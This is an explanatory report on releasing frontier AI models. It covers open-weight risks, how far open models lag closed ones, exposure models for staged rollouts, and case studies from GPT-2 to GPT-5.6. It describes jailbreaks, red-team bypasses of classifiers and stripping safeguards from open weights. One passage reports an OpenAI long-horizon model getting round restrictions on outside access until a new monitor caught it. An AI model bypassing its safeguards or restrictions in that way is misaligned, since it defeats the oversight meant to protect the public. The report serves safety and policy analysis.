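OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss less heavily. It reused an earlier filter for weapons-related material and cut several biology datasets by about half. gpt-oss still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but a model can probably still learn a lot from half of a large dataset.

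Maiwald and colleagues also mention a newer technique that would suit a developer who wants some users to keep the dangerous ability. During training, the developer confines the relevant knowledge to a small set of parameters, which it then deletes from the published version. Trusted users could access the complete version through a hosted service. The developer would still need to test whether someone could restore the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning the public version.

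### How far behind are open models?

The safeguards on a hosted model keep an ability from criminals only until an open-weight model has the same ability, so how long those safeguards remain useful depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

In mid-2026, the Institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on company networks, it got only as far as the even older Opus 4.5. The research group Epoch AI later used its own hacking index to estimate a lag of 6 to 7 months (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in general ability by finding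 when a public closed model first reached each open model's score.

| What was measured | Date of estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (the Institute) | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (the Institute) | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, best open model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
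| General ability, best American open model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures don't form a trend, because each source used different tests and dated the lag differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December only because another 29 days had passed. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses results from 17 tests, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A model may have seen a public test's questions during training, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth for the models it covers. Closed models that companies haven't released may be further ahead still.

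A lag in months also doesn't measure how dangerous the newly available ability is. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the Institute had seen, and it cautioned that its 4-to-7-month estimate didn't predict how soon open models would match them. By October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5.5's 162 and Mythos Preview's 165. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. If the scores are about right, GPT-5.5's safeguards, which took the Institute's experts six hours to break, kept that level of ability from the public for about half a year.

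Open-weight models already have abilities that are useful to attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

Amazon's Ergo shows how quickly the debate over a hosted model can become outdated. In June, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported. On 1 December, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which has about the same general score as Fable 5. That score doesn't show whether Ergo is equally good at finding software flaws, but if it is, anyone with the weights can use that ability after removing any safeguards Amazon built in.

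### The case for openness

Open-weight models have advantages that a hosted service can't easily offer. The Institute points out that an organisation can run one on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Fable 5's users lost access for almost three weeks in June, which couldn't have happened with a model they had downloaded. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) also credits open weights with driving innovation, transparency and competition. Some safety research, including some of the Institute's own, requires direct access to the weights, and outsiders can do it on an open model without asking the developer's permission.

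Security teams also benefit from open-weight models. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes how defenders can use such a model to review code and sort vulnerability reports when the material can't leave their internal systems, though they then have to provide their own monitoring and access controls. Low prices help smaller teams, but attackers pay the same prices. The Institute estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

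Open models can also help people wrongly blocked by a hosted model's classifiers. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a biology researcher's blog post, compares several models' answers to a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all four open-weight models answered. An expert colleague graded the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored highest, at 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. One question and one grader can't establish which models are better at biology.

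An open release can add little risk when similar models are already available. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss, and *Malla* provides some early evidence for it. The uncensored Llama 2 derivative behind FreedomGPT was worse at writing malicious code and phishing emails than two older OpenAI models, one of which was behind another service in the study. Switching from those hosted models to the derivative would therefore have made someone less capable at both tasks.

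The argument weakens when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose ten open models are released in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little, yet the best open model now scores 30 points higher than before the first release. The argument also doesn't cover the first open model to reach a new level of ability, where a mistake would do the most harm.

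Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, and no developer could do that with published weights. It is therefore reasonable to ask for stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a hosted one. A developer that is unsure can publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, but it can't take back any version it has published.

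## How is a staged rollout supposed to reduce exposure?

A staged rollout widens access to a model in steps instead of opening it to everyone at once. Developers hope to find and fix bypasses while few people can exploit them, to keep likely misusers away from the model, and to give defenders time to prepare before attackers have the same abilities. Fixing a bypass early can prevent most of the exposure it would have caused. However, ordinary users in a small trial probably won't find the bypass, because so few of them are trying to break the model.

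### What a developer can hold back

Staging originally meant releasing a model one size at a time. Larger models tend to write more reliably, and OpenAI feared misuse of the largest GPT-2, so it released the model in four sizes over nine months in 2019 (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). The term is now used more loosely. In *Staged release*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman notes that for hosted models it means releasing narrowly at first and using that time to notice and fix problems.

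| What the developer stages | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| User group | Selected partners only | The public |
| Model size | A smaller, weaker version | The full model |
| Features | No fine-tuning or agent tools, or a hosted service without the weights | All features, and perhaps the weights |
| Safeguard level | Classifiers with a wide safety margin | A narrower margin, once the classifiers are more precise |
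| Traffic share | A random 1% of requests go to the new model | All requests do |

Developers often combine these, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to different users with different safeguards.

A random 1% of traffic should contain about 1% of the criminals, so the developer sees the common kinds of misuse on a small scale. A group of vetted banks and hospitals is safer to start with because it contains almost no criminals, but the developer learns little from it about how criminals will attack the model.

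For an open-weight model, the usual proposal is to offer a hosted version first. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving trusted partners or the public access through an API, then publishing the weights only if the developer is confident that the risk is minimal. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), each stage gives the developer time to study how people use the model and to add safety measures before releasing the next, more powerful version.

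Only changes to the model itself remain in place after the weights are published, so adding a classifier during the hosted stage isn't enough. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), which concerns models that can make sexual videos of real people, gives the example of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a particular ability. Fine-tuning can often undo unlearning too, so a hosted stage is most useful if the developer is willing to cancel the open release when the results are bad.

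### Finding faults on a small scale

OpenAI had some success with this approach in 2026, when it gave limited, monitored internal access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not caught, such as getting round restrictions meant to block outside access. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. These faults were the model's own behaviour rather than jailbreaks by users, but OpenAI found and addressed them before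 wider release.

A small stage can easily miss rare faults because it gives them few chances to occur. Suppose every query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. A stage with 10,000 queries would have only about a 10% chance of producing one, while a release with 10 million queries would almost certainly do so.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from a small sample. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful answer, even if that answer never appears in testing, and convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger sample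 would be to produce the harmful answer.

In one study, 86% of the misuse forecasts made from 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 prompts. That is a wide margin, but such a forecast is more informative than a trial that only reports no failures. The forecasting method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers, so it can't predict what happens when somebody invents a new kind of jailbreak.

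Before releasing a model, developers can also estimate how it will behave by having it write the next reply in real conversations between users and an older model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method across four releases, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The test tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

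The simulation's estimates of the rates themselves were less reliable. One fault in GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 rather than 1.7. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for that model were not significantly better than assuming its rates would match the previous model's. The simulation covers ordinary use well without giving outsiders access to the new model. But it reuses conversations people had with the old model, so it can't include attacks that somebody will invent for the new one. A developer still needs people to attack the new model before or during the first stage.

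### The invented release with a stage added

The hypothetical release in the first section attracted 1,000 misuse attempts a day. A public bypass worked for seven days, and exposure for the month was 4,660. Suppose the developer instead limits access so that 1% of those attempts reach the model for 14 days, then gives full access for 30 days.

If someone finds the bypass during the first stage and the developer again needs seven days to close it, only six attempts a day succeed that week. Exposure is then about 643 successful attempts, with about 43 from the first stage and 600 from the 30 days of full access. If nobody finds the bypass until after wide release, the first stage adds only about three successes and the total is about 4,663, almost the same as without a first stage.

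An immediate full release would have led to 4,940 successes over the same 44 days. Keeping out 99% of attempts for two weeks prevents only about 277 of these by itself, because the people kept out can try again later. Fixing the bypass before they arrive prevents another 4,020.

The benefit of the stage thus depends mainly on the chance that someone finds the bypass in time. Let λ be the average number of times a day that someone would discover it at full access, f the share of that discovery effort present in the stage, and D the length of the stage in days. If discoveries occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one during the stage is

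q = 1 − exp(−λfD),

and expected exposure is 643q + 4,663(1 − q). With λ = 1, meaning one discovery a day on average at full access, the results are as follows.

| Stage | f | D | Chance of finding the bypass | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users only | 0.01 | 14 days | 13% | 4,140 |
| Ordinary users, longer stage | 0.01 | 30 days | 26% | 3,620 |
| Some red-teamers added | 0.05 | 14 days | 50% | 2,640 |
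| Many red-teamers added | 0.2 | 14 days | 94% | 890 |

With only ordinary users, the stage would have to last 280 days to give a 94% chance of finding the bypass. Adding red-teamers shortens the stage because they increase the effort to find bypasses without increasing misuse.

The formula assumes that there is only one bypass, that whoever finds it tells the developer, and that the fix works completely. If a criminal finds the bypass during the stage and keeps quiet, it is still open at wide release. Nobody has measured λ for a real model. If the bypass were ten times harder to find, the stage with many red-teamers would catch it only 24% of the time, though the public would also take longer to find it.

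The formula also counts bypasses that testers find too late to fix before the stage ends. With many red-teamers, the chance of finding the bypass is 75% within the first week and 94% by the end of the second. If someone finds it on day 12 and the developer still opens the model on schedule, the bypass then works for three days in the stage and four at full access, and exposure is about 2,940. A developer can avoid this by ending the stage once it has shown that its fixes work, rather than on a fixed date.

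### The adaptation buffer

Exposure is the number of successful misuse attempts, but each success does less harm if the potential victims have prepared. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this gap, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen society's defenses.

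Toner argues that an AI ability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time. The first model to have it may need a world-class computing centre, but within a couple of years a similar model may run on a good home computer. Keeping a fixed level of ability from criminals forever would require controlling more and more people and machines, with less and less effect. Toner therefore recommends making good use of a temporary buffer, which developers and governments can lengthen by delaying wide availability or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

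Toner, who disclaims expertise in cybersecurity and biology, offers a rough list of uses for the time in both fields. For cybersecurity, the list includes helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their defenses and putting new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers can use them. For biology, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing vaccines. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for reducing the harm an AI ability causes at a given level of spread, because controlling the spread becomes harder as more developers appear.

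Two weeks of restricted access would be far too short for most of the work defenders must do to find the flaws in their software and install patches. Even the months that open models take to catch up may not be enough. Toner accepts this, and also that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

A developer can use the time better by choosing early users who protect other people. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access. For low-risk abilities, it recommends promoting the model widely to defenders. For riskier ones, the developer would check users' identities and control which abilities they get, and for the most dangerous, only a few selected defenders would get access. Software suppliers are good candidates for early access because one repair can protect all their customers. In the paper's most restrictive example, the operator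 keeps the model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defenses for them.

### What can defeat a stage

Early users are often the people least likely to attack the model, because the developer picks people it trusts and they may want to keep their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should choose them, partly because outside auditors may otherwise worry about losing access if they share unflattering results. If none of the early users try to break the safeguards, f is close to zero no matter how many users there are.

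Friendly users can still help a developer measure false positives, where safeguards block legitimate work. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company wanted its limited preview to show whether legitimate users could complete normal work, as well as whether the safeguards limited misuse. Expert red-teamers continued their attacks during the preview. A developer needs both groups because each provides information the other can't.

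The results of a stage also apply only to the safeguards in place at the time. If the developer loosens them or replaces a classifier just before wide release, the public gets a version that nobody attacked during the earlier stages. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI changed the safeguards after testers had done their work, and they couldn't verify the final version.

Leaks can end a stage early. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later. Outsiders can also gain unauthorized access to a hosted model, though the developer can at least cut them off once it notices them. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), outsiders reportedly gained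 access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, although they didn't use it for cybersecurity purposes.

A competitor can also release a similar model to everyone. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) pointed out in May that GPT-5.5 was already generally available, and that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good if the user gave it more help. Such a release shortens defenders' head start and gives misusers an alternative, particularly if the competitor's safeguards are weak. The first developer can still find faults in its own safeguards.

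### Delay and unequal access

A stage keeps out far more legitimate users than misusers. Suppose the invented model would receive a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Admitting 1% of requests for 14 days delays about 13.8 million harmless ones. Compared with immediate full release, the stage prevents about 800 successful misuse attempts if it relies on ordinary users and about 4,050 if it includes many red-teamers. The stage delays about 17,000 harmless requests for each successful misuse attempt it prevents without red-teamers, and about 3,400 with them.

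Most people can use an older model in the meantime, so delaying an answer usually does less harm than never giving one. The delay may not be justified to prevent phishing emails, but it may be reasonable to prevent help with a biological weapon. Staging only the dangerous features would reduce the harm, because people could use the rest of the model from the first day.

Some groups lose more from waiting than others. OpenAI complained that government-requested limits on GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and foreign partners. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that if attackers get similar abilities by stealing a model or using an open one, defenders without access become increasingly vulnerable. Access can also depend on where an organisation is based. Anthropic launched Mythos in April 2026, but PPC Land reports that the European Commission didn't confirm an agreement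 for its own access until 1 June.

A developer that chooses its early users can also use early access to reward favoured customers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the tiers instead, with levels for learning, exploration and advanced work. This would limit commercial favouritism but give regulators the same power to favour some users.

### Is staging unnecessary if other safeguards work?

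Stein-Perlman doubts that staging adds much for a well-defended hosted model. Most new models are only slightly more capable than existing ones, so there is little need to introduce them gradually. If a company also tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error, makes the model hard to jailbreak and monitors its use, staging "seems superfluous" to Stein-Perlman.

The invented example supports this reasoning, because early repair can prevent only the exposure that the bypass would have added. If a narrow jailbreak would raise the month's exposure from 600 to 803, early repair can prevent about 200. If the developer can close a broad bypass after one day, exposure without a stage is 1,180, and finding the bypass early prevents at most 580. A developer with strong safeguards and fast repairs therefore has much less to gain from a stage than one with neither.

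But Stein-Perlman thought that no company was yet doing everything else very well. That still appears true, given how quickly government testers broke GPT-5.6's safeguards. He also expected staging to become more important once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. His argument therefore supports using short stages for minor updates, but it doesn't justify skipping a stage for a model with substantially greater hacking or biological abilities.

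He tentatively recommends releasing leading models at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Alternatively, a company could give fuller access only to trusted users, or to a group of others small enough to monitor closely. Restricting scaffolding would be difficult because users usually build it themselves, but a reader of the post suggested that rate limits and monitoring could prevent some forms of it. The same reader argued that staging is especially important when a developer plans to publish the weights.

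### What the rules ask for

The European Union's voluntary code of practice mentions staging but doesn't require it. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code must adopt appropriate safety measures, and staged access is one of eight examples. A company could limit API access to vetted users, expand access based on monitoring after release, or withhold the weights at first. It may also choose to run additional tests when user access changes. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

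President Trump signed an order on early access on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would then choose trusted partners together.

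News reports and legal summaries often describe this as 30 days before public release, as Hayes, Jolson and colleagues do in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. But in the order, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", so the public might have to wait longer. Hayes and colleagues warn that the review could delay businesses that depend on new models. According to Mondaq, officials had earlier considered a 90-day review.

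The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but developers may feel they have little choice. A company that refuses could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation, according to Mondaq. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance when OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Critics told them that an informal system with no published criteria or right of appeal would let officials discriminate between companies.

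The framework is better suited to giving defenders a head start than to finding jailbreaks. Its classified tests measure what a model can do, and the order doesn't direct anyone to attack the safeguards, so thirty days of government access would raise the chance of finding a bypass only if the testers also looked for one. To help defenders, the order provides for a clearing house to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs the US cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Moussouris feared that these kinds of organisations would never qualify for Mythos.

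## Have staged rollouts measurably reduced exposure?

No one has reliably measured how much exposure a staged rollout has prevented. In the four best-documented cases, developers used the early stage to study the model or improve its safeguards, and in one, defenders found thousands of software flaws. But other things changed at the same time, so nobody can say whether the public releases were safer than immediate ones would have been.

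### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version as soon as it came out, so the staging limited only how strong a model people could get at a given time.

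OpenAI monitored public forums during those nine months. It said in November that people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Staging may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful to criminals. The second explanation seems more likely, because no obvious increase in misuse followed the release of the largest version.

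OpenAI also used the stages for research. In May it published sample text from all four sizes so that others could build detectors of machine-written text. By November its own detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down 6.72, so releasing the largest would add little to what was already public.

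On 22 August, two days after OpenAI published its 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its largest model for another two and a half months, although anyone could already download a similar one.

### DALL-E 2, 2022

OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E 2 as a hosted service, so it could count violations of its rules instead of searching forums for them. It started with a small group in April 2022 and by May was adding up to 1,000 people a week. On 18 May, it reported that users had made more than 3 million images and that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts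 responsible. That is at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 images downloaded or shared publicly.

This rate includes only violations that the systems detected. OpenAI had also admitted this group of users slowly and partly chosen it, so the rate may reflect who the users were more than how well the safeguards worked.

OpenAI changed several safeguards before widening access. By July it was rejecting uploaded photos with realistic faces and requests for pictures of public figures, and it said it had made its content filters more accurate. That month it began inviting a million people from the waiting list. In September it allowed users to upload faces again, citing better safeguards, and on the 28th it opened the service to everyone.

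By then, users were making more than 2 million images a day, nearly 30 times the average over the first six weeks. To keep daily violations from rising, OpenAI would have had to cut the violation rate by a similar factor. In its September announcement, OpenAI said the filters had improved but gave no new rate. DALL-E 2 has the clearest early misuse figures of the four cases, but no matching figures from after wide release.

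### From Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The public got access to a model of this class about two months later, with the release of Fable 5 on 9 June.

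The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reports that the project's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. The company then added about 150 organisations in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare.

Separately, Anthropic used the model to scan open-source software. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated. If the unchecked serious ones are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws.

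Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the patch. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out in June that almost none of the flaws found had been patched, and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to understand its data. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic seems to have recognised the patching problem, because when it expanded the project it promised to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

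Secrecy made the results harder to check. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that partners initially agreed to keep their findings confidential, but that Anthropic let them publish a month after the launch. Keeping unpatched flaws confidential makes sense, but there is less reason to withhold totals, such as how many flaws each partner had repaired, which would have shown how well defenders were using their head start.

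A small group of unauthorised users also gained access on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group, from a private Discord channel, guessed the model's web address. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group based its guess on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, according to Fortune (2026). The group was still using the model when the press reported the breach later in April, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. Even when a model is restricted to 50 organisations, the restriction depends on everyone with access at those organisations and at the developer's contractors.

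While the partners used Mythos Preview, Anthropic built the safeguards for a public version. In one internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could restart or go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic found Fable 5 more resistant than its earlier public models, and at launch the company had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks.

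The two months gave Anthropic time to do this work, but there is little sign that the work depended on partners using the model. Anthropic credits its own staff, a bug bounty and outside red teams for the safeguard tests. Glasswing partners were using the model to search for software flaws, which is much of what Fable 5's classifiers were meant to stop the public from doing. The partners weren't using those classifiers, so they couldn't find ways around them. AWS was a Glasswing partner from the start, but Amazon's researchers reported the "fix this code" bypass only after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic might have learned of it sooner by giving the partners Fable 5, with its classifiers on, for two weeks before the launch.

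### GPT-5.6, 2026

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the request of two White House offices. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

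The preview began on 26 June with about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI didn't disclose their names. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reports that on 7 July the company said it was expanding the preview globally and would launch the models publicly two days later. The Commerce Department had approved the wider release after more government testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, which cites Axios. The restricted stage lasted 13 days.

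Some outsiders had the model much earlier. Four private red teams started attacking it on 3 June, and MagicPath AI's chief executive wrote that he had been testing it "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). OpenAI therefore had more than the 13 days to learn from people outside the company.

OpenAI published one system card at the start of the preview and another at the end, and comparing them may show what changed. The percentages in the table below are recall, the share of high-risk test examples that the monitoring system caught.

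| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Hacking, prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Hacking, answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Biology, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Success rate of the best automated jailbreak, after fixes | 0% | 0% |
| UK AI Security Institute's safeguard tests | No results | Universal hacking jailbreaks in every round |

Monitoring recall rose by about three points on hacking prompts but fell by one overall. OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples, so these changes may be noise. OpenAI had reduced the automated jailbreak's success rate from 10% to zero before the preview began, so the preview didn't cause that improvement.

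OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the July document, describes repairs that may have come later. OpenAI says that before the launch it fixed everything the four private teams found. It doesn't date these repairs or the ones it made after the Institute's reports. It could have made them in early June, when no preview partner had access, or in the last week before the public launch.

In the July card, OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" related to hacking than those on earlier models. The share of harmful requests caught could have risen tenfold only if the old safeguards caught less than a tenth of them, and OpenAI says Sol's reasoning monitor performs about as well as GPT-5.5's. Most of the increase probably comes from a wider safety margin, which also blocks more harmless work. OpenAI acknowledges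 this and lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model. It had said the preview would show whether legitimate users could work normally, but its July account of the safeguards includes no results from the partners.

An outside test suggests that OpenAI missed a chance to improve its biology safeguards during the preview. After the limited release, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models. Sol responded correctly to 99% of safe prompts. OpenAI's biology filters were off when SecureBio tested the model's abilities, but the report doesn't make clear whether they were on for this test. If they were off, the finished product may have refused more. An early stage is supposed to expose this kind of weakness in time to fix it, but the biology recall figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6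 Preview System Card* (2026) are the same as those in the July card.

The evidence from after the public launch is mixed. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks in the week of 13 July included no universal jailbreak for Sol. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a recent universal jailbreak had got Sol to help with cyberattacks. They don't say when it was found, so it could be one of the jailbreaks that the Institute found before launch. If it was new, somebody found it within 25 days of general release.

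OpenAI has since widened access to the models, but kept some abilities restricted after 9 July. In August it released updated versions of Sol and the smaller Luna to replace GPT-5.5 Instant, and said they had the same set of safeguards. Approved defenders can use more of the models' abilities through two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI says the first tier offers general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and the second offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

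### Which aims do the cases support?

The four cases support the three aims of a staged rollout to different degrees.

| Case | Fixing bypasses early | Keeping misusers out | Giving defenders time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No support: OpenAI found no misuse to fix | Weak: anyone could download each version | Some: researchers built detectors |
| DALL-E 2 | Moderate: OpenAI saw real violations and changed its filters | Moderate: access grew slowly and OpenAI banned violators | No evidence |
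| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | Weak: partners weren't using Fable 5's classifiers | Moderate: a few outsiders got in on the first day | Moderate: partners found many flaws, but had patched few by June |
| GPT-5.6 | Moderate: OpenAI fixed what testers found, but the preview's contribution is unclear | Moderate: only about 20 organisations had access, but for 13 days | Weak: too short for most repairs |

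Keeping misusers out is the easiest aim to achieve, because a developer that admits only 20 organisations excludes almost everyone. It is also the least useful by itself, because people who can't attack the model this week can try when access opens up, as the hypothetical rollout in the previous section showed.

The Mythos case has the strongest evidence that defenders used their early access, but the length of their head start is less certain. GPT-5.5 was released publicly in the same month as Mythos Preview, and if Schneier is right that other models were just as good at finding flaws, attackers who could get past those models' safeguards had similar help within weeks. Glasswing may still have done more good than an ordinary release, because Anthropic organised the partners and focused on important software. That benefit would come from organising defenders, which a developer can do without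 restricting everyone else's access.

DALL-E 2 is the clearest example of early repair because the violations came from real users. The GPT-5.6 repairs came from red teams, which a developer can hire without releasing anything.

### Better safeguards or better timing?

A fall in the number of known jailbreaks would not show that staging works, because developers improve their classifiers between releases regardless of staging. 0DIN's count of working jailbreaks fell sharply from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but Fable 5's new classifiers could account for the entire drop. Anthropic would have had just as long to build them if it had kept Mythos Preview internal for two months.

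Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 removes some of these differences, since the same company built both and the Institute attacked both. The Institute broke GPT-5.5 in six hours, as The Decoder also reported, and often broke GPT-5.6 within hours. While attacking GPT-5.6, it could read the safety monitor's reasoning, see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, and watch the classifiers' verdicts. A real attacker would have none of this access. If the Institute had less help with GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 may have been harder to break, even though the times were similar.

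Developers and governments also tend to stage the models that worry them most. Officials asked for the GPT-5.6 preview because of cybersecurity concerns like those behind the restrictions on Fable 5, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Dangerous models attract more attackers and testers, so a staged model may have more reported jailbreaks than an unstaged one even if staging works. Comparing staged and unstaged releases could therefore make staging look better or worse than it is.

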